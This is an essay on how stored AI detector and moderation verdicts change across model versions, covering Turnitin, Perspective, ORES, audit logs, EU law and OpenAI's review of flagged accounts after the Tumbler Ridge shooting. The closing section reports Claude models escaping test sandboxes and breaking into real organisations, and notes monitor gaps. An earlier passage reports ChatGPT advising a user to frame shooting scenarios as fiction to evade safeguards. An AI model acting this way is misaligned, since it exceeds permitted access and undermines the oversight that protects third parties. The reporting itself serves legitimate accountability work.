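In *AI Writing Detection*, a thread on Turnitin's user forum, an educator described a student whose first draft showed signs of AI writing, whose revised draft scored 0 percent and whose final version scored 100 percent. The student's supervisor had followed the work through several drafts. A Turnitin employee replied that the October update might explain the increase, depending on when the student submitted each draft. The employee also pointed to writing assistants such as Grammarly and was confident the results were accurate.

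The educator could distinguish between these explanations by resubmitting the revised draft to the current detector. If the detector now flagged it, the update would explain at least part of the jump. If the draft still scored 0 percent, the jump would be due to differences in the text, which is plausible because the student said the final version was based on the first draft. Neither result would prove who wrote the essay, but the panel would be less likely to mistake a change in the detector for a change in the student's behaviour. The test requires the old report, the old draft and the date of each score.

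An unchanged score can look different after an update. In July 2024 Turnitin replaced exact scores between 1 and 19 percent with an asterisk in new reports, because low scores carry a risk of false positives. Older reports still show the number. If a June report shows 15 percent and an August report on the same paper shows an asterisk, the detector may have produced the same score both times.

### The same text with a different toxicity score

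Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without announcing every change, and users could not call an earlier version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old text with the API. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences. Researchers give a language model the first part of each sentence, called the prompt, and check whether the model's continuation is toxic. A prompt counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

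| | Original scores, before September 2020 | New scores, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring at least 0.75 | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46 percent on these counts, although the paper's text gives 49 percent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

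Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The old version gave "Are you developing an IoT product" a score of 0.78, and the new one gave it 0.02. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The new version also caught swear words inside longer invented words, which the old one had missed. But researchers had used the old scores for years as if they were a fixed property of the text.

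The update also changed rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, compared 37 language models on several measures, including the share of their output that Perspective classified as toxic. HELM scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored output in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxic share changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places even though its share stayed at 10.1 percent, so a stored rank can go out of date when only other models' scores change.

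Published research had the same problem. UDDIA is a method for making language models less toxic. Its inventors compared it with older methods using scores copied from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's output a few months after publication, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. The other methods' scores fell too, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had in the original comparison.

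Updating only some of the scores can create a new error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they rescore a model's output but keep the old labels on the prompts, the "toxic" group still contains thousands of harmless prompts like the one about the IoT product. Models then look less toxic than they do when the same version of the detector scores both prompts and outputs. An operator who re-evaluates part of a collection has to avoid the same mistake when calculating, for example, how many flagged users broke the rules again.

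Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set, a fixed group of texts that they rescore whenever they add a model. If any control score changes, the benchmark should rescore everything. This is a low-effort way to detect an unannounced update, and it would work for any detector that a company rents from someone else. It can miss an update that affects only kinds of text outside the control set, so the set should include borderline items and several languages.

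The comparison was possible only because other researchers had saved both the text and its original scores. If they had overwritten the scores after each update, nobody could have measured the change.

### What remains after Perspective closes

Jigsaw is closing Perspective API. According to the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move directly to a replacement. From January 2027, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score by running the text again.

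*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the API. In 29 of them, researchers used the API to filter text before training language models on it. A corrected score cannot add the removed text to a model that has already finished training.

Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve what they could. The archive holds scores, record identifiers and query details, but not the texts, some of which may no longer be available from their original sources. Researchers can use it as a fixed baseline for comparing new detectors. It cannot recover scores from earlier versions of Perspective unless someone saved them at the time, and it has no scores for texts outside the 77 datasets. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the models so that people can rerun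 them.

### A threshold belongs to one version

Perspective's users had no version number to save. OpenAI's moderation service offers one, but many developers may not use it. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a dated model, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", and an alias, "omni-moderation-latest". Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI can switch the alias to a new model at any time. A developer who saves only the alias won't be able to tell later which model gave the verdict, except perhaps from the verdict's date.

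OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate policies based on its moderation scores, and a past upgrade shows why. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a post on a developer forum, quotes older documentation that told developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. For the model released in September 2024, OpenAI calibrated the scores to reflect how likely the content was to match each category. A score of 0.4 is therefore meant to indicate likelihood if it came from the newer model, but not if it came from the older one.

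To recalibrate, a developer needs a sample of items whose correct labels are known. Suppose a forum flags posts that score above 0.4, and that the old model wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless posts at this threshold. After an upgrade, the forum runs the new model on 1,000 posts that its staff have judged harmless. If 20 of them score above 0.55, a threshold of 0.55 keeps the false-positive rate at 2 percent. The forum should also run the new model on known harmful posts, since the detection rate may have changed even if the false-positive rate has not.

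The forum should keep the old threshold with the old scores. If it applied the new threshold of 0.55 to scores from the previous model, it would clear some posts that neither model would have cleared at its own threshold.

### How ORES handled new versions

ORES gave Wikipedia's volunteers an estimate of how likely each edit was to be damaging. It saved each score under a name that identified the wiki, the edit and the model, such as "enwiki:123456:damaging" (Halfaker and Geiger, *ORES*, 2019). The service could return a recently saved score in about 50 milliseconds, 20 times faster than computing a new one, and saved scores answered about 80 percent of requests.

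The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, numbered each version of a model and returned that number with every score. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES & notes (August 19th, 2016)* gives an example in which version 0.1.1 put the probability that an edit was damaging at 28.6 percent, and version 0.1.2 put it at 18.0 percent for the same edit. The engineers had trained both versions on the same data, and the difference came from randomness in training. They advised anyone who stored ORES scores to discard them when the version number changed.

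ORES also published suggested thresholds for its models. In the same announcement, a threshold of 0.492 caught 75 percent of damaging edits and spared volunteers from checking 87 percent of all edits. A threshold of 0.173 caught 90 percent of damaging edits and spared volunteers from checking 75 percent of all edits. Other programs could read these figures automatically after each update, so nobody had to recalibrate by hand. At either threshold, the example edit would have received the same verdict from both versions. But a program with its own fixed threshold of 0.2 would have flagged the edit before the update and passed it afterwards.

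Wikimedia's *UX check RC Filters in beta* describes a problem with this system that a tester found on a trial site after a later update gave the damage model a new version number. Recent Changes, the page where volunteers look for vandalism, searched only for scores from the current version, so it treated earlier edits as unscored even though their scores were still in the database. A volunteer who filtered for edits that were "very likely bad" would have seen only those made after the update, and the tester expected the gap to last for up to 30 days.

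The engineers considered three responses:

- They could do nothing and wait for new edits to fill the list.
- They could show the old scores but apply the new model's thresholds, which one engineer warned "may produce strange results".
- They could rescore the latest edits and store the new scores in separate rows, so that the page used the new row and ignored the old one.

They preferred to rescore, and one of them believed Wikimedia staff already had a script that they commonly ran when releasing a new model. The gap appeared on the trial site, and there is no record of one on the live Wikipedia in the discussion.

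A cleanup script in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* by default deletes every score from an out-of-date version, and Wikimedia engineers proposed running it daily. Deleting old scores is sensible for a page that helps volunteers find today's vandalism, but less suitable if a new editor later asks why a tool flagged their work, because the score behind the flag may be gone.

Keeping the detector can make up for some of this loss. Wikimedia has moved its ORES models to a newer system called Lift Wing and no longer trains them, but still offers them for download. A researcher can run one on an old edit if the edit is still available and the model is the right version. Nobody will be able to do this with Perspective after December.

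### Keeping both verdicts

In an append-only record, existing rows never change. Each time a detector judges an item, the system adds a new row with enough detail to explain the verdict.

| What each row stores | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The item's identifier and a hash of its content | To see whether the item itself changed |
| The detector's name and exact version | To see whether the detector changed |
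| The score, the threshold and the version of the rules | To see whether a stricter threshold or rule explains a flip |
| The time from which the verdict applies | To know when the item was harmful or safe |
| The time the system recorded the verdict | To know when the system could have acted on it |
| The reason for the entry | To tell a routine rescan from an appeal or an outside report |

The system should add a row even when the verdict stays the same. Otherwise, an auditor cannot tell a file that the new detector cleared from one it never checked.

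The two times in the table are useful for different questions. When Anthropic raised its rating of the February 2026 risk from very low to low, the new rating applied from February, but the company did not record it until August. Someone who asks how risky the models were in February should use the later rating, while someone who asks what Anthropic believed in February should use the earlier one. Database designers call a table with both times *bitemporal*. The valid time is when something was true, and the transaction time is when the database recorded it.

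To answer either question, the system follows one rule:

verdict for moment *V*, as known on date *K* = the most recently recorded row among those recorded by *K* that apply at *V*

A system can store a new verdict beside the old one without acting on it. A separate policy determines which verdict is in force, and it can keep the old one if the new detector is more likely to be wrong about that kind of item. If an antivirus engine flags a file for a single day and the system overwrites each verdict with the next, the record won't show why the system quarantined the file that day.

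Some corrections withdraw a verdict without giving a new score. For nine days in December 2023, a bug let Turnitin score submissions of fewer than 300 words, which it normally rejects because its detector is less accurate on short texts. Each of those reports should get a new row that withdraws the old verdict and gives the reason. Rescoring the paper would repeat the mistake, and deleting the report would leave a teacher's earlier decision unexplained.

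Storing old verdicts beside new ones costs little. Ten verdicts for each of a billion items, at 200 bytes per row, take up two terabytes. That costs $40 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the price used earlier for transcripts. Keeping the items themselves costs more, but without them the record can only show what earlier detectors concluded.

The greater risk is that someone acts on a withdrawn verdict. A moderator who finds "harmful" in a user's history may not notice that it was later withdrawn. Ordinary staff and automated systems should therefore see only the current verdict, and the full history should be limited to people who handle audits and appeals. Keeping a false accusation on file may also conflict with a person's right to have their data corrected or deleted, so the record needs a way to remove personal details when the law requires it.

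An append-only record is useful as evidence only if its owner cannot change it secretly. A common safeguard is to store a hash of the previous row in each row. Changing an old row then breaks every link after it, and an outsider who holds a copy of a recent hash can detect the change.

### An auditor's question

Suppose an email arrives on March 2 with a link to a harmless page, and an attacker replaces the page with a fake login page the next day. An employee clicks the link on March 4 and enters a password. An auditor later asks whether the mail system should have stopped the employee. The system's record contains three rows.

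| Recorded | Applies from | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, 9 a.m. | March 2, 9 a.m. | Safe | Detector version 4, score 0.12, threshold 0.80 |
| March 9, 11 a.m. | March 9, 11 a.m. | Harmful | Detector version 5, score 0.93, threshold 0.85 |
| March 12, 4 p.m. | March 3, 2 p.m. | Harmful | The web host's logs, which show when the page changed |

The auditor can now ask three questions about the moment of the click.

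**Was the page harmful on March 4?** Yes, because all three rows are now available, and the latest one that applies on March 4 comes from the web host's logs.

**What did the system know on March 4?** It had only the first row, so its verdict was "safe".

On March 10, the stored verdict for the March 4 click was still "safe", because the records listed the page as harmful only from March 9 onwards.

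The decision to allow the click can therefore be judged separately from the company's later response. The system had no "harmful" verdict to act on when the employee clicked, although the auditor may still ask why it relied on a two-day-old check. From March 9 the company had good reason to look for earlier clicks and reset passwords as a precaution, even though it did not yet know when the page had changed. If it waited until March 12, the auditor could fairly criticise the three-day delay.

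A simpler record would have misled the auditor. If the system had overwritten the first verdict, only "harmful" would remain, and the company might appear to have let an employee open a page it knew was dangerous. If the system had left the first verdict alone, the auditor would see only "safe" and miss the attack. An append-only log with only recording times would show which verdict the system held at any time, but the last finding would be dated March 12, and the auditor couldn't tell that the page was already harmful on March 4.

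The detector's version matters too. The second row differs from the first in both detector and evidence, because version 5 fetched a page that version 4 had never checked. To find out whether version 4 would have caught the attack, the company would have to run it on the March 9 copy of the page. If version 4 also scored that copy above its threshold, more frequent checks would have helped more than a better detector.

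The record cannot show everything the company knew. If another employee had reported the page to the help desk on March 3 and nobody had entered the report, the table would look the same.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs that could support an audit of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use.

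Providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless another law sets a different period, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Organisations that use the system must also keep logs for at least six months under Article 26(6), according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the industrial company BAUER GROUP.

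These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the current start dates depend on the type of system.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

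The Annex III duties would otherwise have started on August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A company that regularly retrains an old detector may therefore need to decide whether an update counts as a significant change.

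Most spam filters and virus scanners are unlikely to be high-risk under the Act. A detector of AI-written exam answers might be, depending on how a school uses it, because Annex III covers some uses in education.

A log can meet the Act's specific requirements and still not answer the auditor's questions. Article 12 gives a detailed minimum list only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input data produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention the model's version, score or threshold, though the general duty to make the system traceable might still require them.

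*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or how people exercised oversight. By that reasoning, the record of a stored verdict should include who reviewed it and what they decided, as well as the detector's result.

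Six months may also be too short. If the company in the example kept its logs only for the minimum period, it could delete the March 4 entry in early September, and an auditor who arrived in October would not find it. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data needed to assess compliance, but such an order cannot restore logs already deleted. An operator that uses verdicts against people should keep the record for at least as long as those people can challenge the decision.

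## Should people be judged again when the rules change?

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then said it would have reported the account under its newer criteria, and Canada's AI minister announced that the company would apply them to other people it had already flagged. No result of that review appears to have been published. The best reason to judge people again is that some may still be dangerous. But an old conversation is weak evidence of a present threat. A review limited to missed threats will also leave wrongful bans in place.

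### The account OpenAI banned

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to alert the police. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Management decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account. A spokesperson later said the activity had not reached the company's threshold for a report, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

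Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. The shooting took place on February 10, 2026.

Sixteen days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered that account today.

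The detector had flagged the first account and the reviewers had agreed that it broke the rules, so a better detector could not have improved that verdict. OpenAI had changed the threshold for the next step, which was telling the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of that work came before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force by early February, checking recent bans against them could have led to a report before the attack. The letter does not give exact dates, and nobody can know what the police would have done with a report.

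### The promised review

Solomon was not satisfied with OpenAI's first response, which he said lacked a "detailed plan", Global News reported. He spoke to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on March 4. Solomon said in a statement, quoted in Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, that he had asked OpenAI to apply its new standards to previously flagged cases and that Altman had confirmed the company was doing so. OpenAI would promptly report to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) any cases it had missed.

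An OpenAI spokesperson told BetaKit about stronger referral criteria but did not specifically confirm the retroactive review (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Osman (2026) reported in The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

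These accounts leave the scope unclear. A one-year limit would take the review back to March 2025, which would include Van Rootselaar's first account but exclude anyone flagged that January. Solomon's request mentions only the RCMP, so it may cover only users in Canada. It also covers only flagged material, so the review would miss any dangerous conversation that OpenAI's detectors did not flag.

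OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives related figures for the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. It does not give the number of the company's own referrals to police over violence or mention the retrospective review. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI finished the review or how many missed cases it found.

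### What the lawsuits dispute

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 more people who were at the school sued in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the main dispute. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the RCMP, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who heads that team, was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

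The answer affects what a retrospective review could achieve. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied a threshold that was too strict, and applying the new one to old cases addresses the problem. If the plaintiffs are right, trained staff already considered the case serious enough to report. New written criteria would then do little unless OpenAI also changed who makes the final decision, and the same people could repeat their mistakes in a review.

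British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

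On December 7 OpenAI asked the federal courts to dismiss the suits. It argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company also said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

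If the courts agree that OpenAI had no duty to warn, it would be hard to argue that the company has a duty to search old cases for warnings it should have given. If they disagree, companies may become more careful about new flags but also more reluctant to reopen old ones. A company that rereads a conversation, concludes that it meets the new criteria and does nothing would be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. A law that required such reviews, or protected companies that carried them out in good faith, would reduce the incentive to avoid them.

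### Reasons to judge people again

A ban closes a person's account but may leave them as dangerous as before. Van Rootselaar was free for eight months after OpenAI closed her account, and she went on using ChatGPT. Malware that a company has quarantined can do no further harm, so rechecking an old decision not to tell the police is more urgent than rechecking most old verdicts on files.

Fairness is another reason for a review. Suppose two people send ChatGPT nearly identical messages about attacking a school, one in June 2025 and the other a year later. If OpenAI reports only the later user, the difference comes from the date, not the danger either person poses. The earlier user's potential victims have the same claim to protection as the later user's.

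The usual objection to retroactive rules is that people should be able to know the rules before they act. This is a good reason not to punish someone for a message that was allowed when they wrote it. It has less force against a referral meant to prevent an attack, because nobody has a legitimate interest in relying on the old rules to plan a shooting. YouTube made a similar distinction when it restricted old videos under its new rules on game violence but did not give their channels strikes. However, a visit from armed police can feel like a punishment whatever the company intended, so this distinction does not settle every case.

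### Reasons for leaving old cases closed

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot activity to police could harm individual privacy. He said people would be reluctant to let Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw no significant difference between emails and chatbots. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, rejected the comparison because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive.

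Mac's reply is a good argument for watching how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. It is a weaker answer to Geist, because a persuasive chatbot may lead people to reveal more than they would in an email, so they have more privacy to lose. Geist objected to lower reporting standards in general, while a review of old flags raises a narrower problem. OpenAI's staff have already read many of these conversations, so another reading by the same team adds little intrusion. People lose much more privacy when the company gives a name and a conversation to the police.

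Stored conversations can also reach more people than the user or the company expected. On December 3, 2026, a US judge refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chats sealed and ordered their release with narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited a US law that protects electronic communications, but the judge found the company had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT. The case concerns a dead mass killer, and a court might well rule differently for a living user who had harmed nobody.

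Many people did not know that OpenAI might report them. In August 2025 the company disclosed in a blog post that human reviewers could refer threatening conversations to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described the angry reaction. A review that went back to March 2025 would include about five months of conversations from before that post. People who thought they were talking privately may have vented in ways they would otherwise have avoided. This is a reason to read their words cautiously, but not to ignore a detailed plan to kill someone.

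Anyone who rereads old flags after Tumbler Ridge knows what one of those users went on to do, and that hindsight may make a violent short story that seemed like fiction in 2025 look like a rehearsal in 2026. The suspicion has some basis. The Canadian Press relays a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fictional. But many people write violent fiction with no plans to hurt anyone. OpenAI could measure the effect of hindsight by hiding the dates and mixing the old cases with recent ones, including some that investigators have already found harmless.

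An old conversation also means something different as time passes. A threat to attack a school "next Friday" is urgent on the day someone writes it. If nine months pass without an attack, the threat may have been empty, or the person may have changed their mind or made another plan. So whether OpenAI *would have* reported the user under the new criteria is a different question from whether it should report them now. Solomon's statement moves directly from the first question to the second. A reviewer should treat the old conversation as a reason to investigate, then look for newer evidence, such as a second account, before deciding.

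Judging old accounts again under new criteria can produce many false reports, because attackers are rare even among people whom a detector has flagged for violence. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 flagged accounts and five of the users are planning an attack. If the new criteria lead it to report four of the five and 2 percent of everyone else, the police will receive 204 reports, 200 of them about people who were planning nothing. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, put OpenAI's usual number of referrals at 15 to 30 a year. This one review would produce about seven times the upper figure.

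If more careful investigation cut the share of false reports from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, there would be 24 reports, four of them about real plans. Each borderline case might take several hours of work, but about 180 innocent people would be spared a police inquiry, and officers would have more time for the four dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process for new flags. Staff first assess the flag in context, and serious cases then get a deeper investigation, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. A retrospective review should not use a quicker process just because it has a long backlog.

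### Looking for wrongful bans as well

Solomon asked OpenAI to find people it should have reported, but not people it should never have banned. A review with only that aim can increase the consequences for a user but never reduce them, even when the reviewer notices an obvious mistake.

If all 10,000 accounts in the example had been banned and 3 percent of the bans were wrong, reviewers looking for the five dangerous users would pass over 300 who were wrongly banned. Since the reviewers read the conversations anyway, noting that a ban looks mistaken would take little extra time. Restoring an account would take longer, because someone would have to confirm that the user was harmless.

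Missed threats arguably deserve priority, because losing a ChatGPT account is much less serious than losing a life. OpenAI also already lets people appeal bans, whereas a future victim cannot appeal a decision not to call the police. But some people won't appeal. A novelist whose account OpenAI closed over a murder scene may have simply opened an account with another company, and the false label would remain.

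Such a label can do more damage now than when OpenAI first applied it. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary promised to strengthen the system that detects returning users. That is a sensible response to Van Rootselaar's second account, but it also makes a wrongful ban harder to escape. An operator should check that an old verdict is correct before giving it new consequences, at least when the person contests it.

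The new referral criteria cover only when to call the police, so they cannot be used to decide whether a ban was right. A review in both directions has to apply the referral criteria to the possible threat and the usage rules to the ban in each case. If a message broke the 2025 rules but would be acceptable today, the company could restore the account.

### Accuracy and correction under the GDPR

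People in the European Union have some legal power over stored judgements about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers opinions about an identifiable person as well as facts. In the 2017 case *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A note that a named user is "planning violence" is very likely personal data too.

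Under Article 5, an organisation must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives the person a right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. Under Article 18, the person can also ask the organisation to restrict how it uses the data while it checks a disputed fact.

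These rights do not let people change every judgement they dislike. In *Nowak* the court explained that whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. An exam candidate cannot correct wrong answers afterwards, because the script is meant to show what they knew that day, but they could object if the examiners had mixed up two scripts. By the same reasoning, "OpenAI's reviewers judged this account a violent threat in June 2025" may remain accurate as a record of the decision after the company changes its verdict. If the company used the same entry in 2026 to block the person as a current threat, the entry could be inaccurate for that purpose. Keeping a dated history and a separate current verdict, as the previous section described, makes it much easier to keep both accurate.

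The GDPR does not explicitly require a company to rerun every judgement when it buys a better detector. What counts as a "reasonable step" depends on the circumstances. A company would struggle to defend a label that its own tests had shown to be wrong, particularly if it was still using the label against someone. It could more easily defend not rechecking millions of old spam scores that no longer affected anyone.

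Article 19 of the GDPR also requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But the GDPR doesn't count public authorities as recipients when they receive data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law, so the duty may not cover a mistaken report to the police. A company that withdraws such a report should tell the police anyway, since they may still be treating the person as a suspect.

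### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge decisions by online services. Article 17 requires a hosting service, one that stores content for its users, to explain why it removed content or suspended an account. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, whether the service used automated tools, and how the person can challenge the decision. Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after they are told of the decision. Platforms must reverse unjustified decisions and cannot leave complaints entirely to automated systems. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform.

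The six-month minimum period for complaints can run out before a better detector or a new rule arrives. A user banned in January might have no right to complain by December, when the company improves the model that flagged them. If the company then judges the case again and imposes a new restriction, that decision should start a new complaint period. Users whose cases are never reopened don't get a new period, so the company could offer one to everyone whose ban relied on a detector it now knows is faulty.

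It is uncertain how far these rights extend to ChatGPT conversations. The complaint rules apply to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that spread users' content to the public, but most chats are private. OpenAI's DSA transparency report for 2025 covers a discussion forum and the video generator Sora, among other services.

Article 18 of the DSA also requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk, because a suspicion is enough and the crime need not be imminent. If the article applies to a service, a retrospective review could trigger the duty, since reviewers may find threats that earlier staff overlooked.

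### The TD Bank lookback

Banks have long had to search old records for suspicious activity they failed to report, a process called a *lookback*. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors said its automated monitoring had left out 92 percent of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, fined the bank $1.3 billion and required a lookback and an independent monitor for four years.

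TD Bank's main failure was that most of the transactions had no stored verdict, so its lookback had to judge them for the first time. OpenAI, by contrast, had already judged Van Rootselaar's account and would now act on it differently. The two reviews are more alike in purpose, since both are meant to find people whom a company should have reported to the authorities.

The bank's review was part of a formal order, and a regulator could penalise the bank for not completing it. The only public record of OpenAI's commitment to its review is a minister's account of a video call. Solomon did ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's safety protocols, and Narcity reported in *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* that this work was under way. The institute can judge from the protocols whether the new criteria are sensible, but not whether OpenAI applied them correctly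 to each old case. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Hayes argues that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under such an act because no Canadian regulator has the power to scrutinise these decisions.

Bank reporting is a poor model in other respects. US law forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported, so customers cannot correct a mistake. Banks and other financial firms also report on suspicion, and they filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. FinCEN can store those reports and search them when an investigation needs them, but police who receive a warning about a possible school shooting have to decide at once whether to send someone to the person's home.

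## What did rechecking old AI agent transcripts find?

Anthropic searched its stored transcripts three times between July and September 2026 and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The biggest search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing as serious that the company did not already know about. One of the four came to light only because staff were collecting files for an outside investigator. In July Anthropic mostly blamed a badly configured test, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned badly and acted recklessly. One of its newer monitors would probably have missed the worst incident.

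### Three searches in seven weeks

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find hidden information, the "flag". The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look. The security company Irregular built all of the exercises, and according to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection until late July.

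On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own test transcripts on July 23. It found suspicious ones that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular on July 27 and began contacting the affected organisations. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of them had not noticed the break-ins and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

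| Search | Transcripts covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | A set that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run |
| Published September 9 | About 481 million, of many kinds | The same four incidents |

In August, Anthropic staff were assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when they discovered that the AI agent they had used for the July search had missed some runs with internet access. One of the missed runs, from January, contained the fourth incident.

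The January run was the earliest of the four cases; the other three dated from April or later. The model reached the internet by the same route that another Claude model used months afterwards. If someone had read the transcript at the time and closed the route, at least one later break-in might not have happened.

The third search covered far more than hacking exercises. It included all transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and many other evaluations, training environments and logs of subagents (agents that work for another agent). Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts in which the first-stage filter had found signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents and, in Anthropic's words, "no other cases of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

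Anthropic already knew about four incidents and scanned the transcripts to check for others. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly presents the scan as necessary to find those four.

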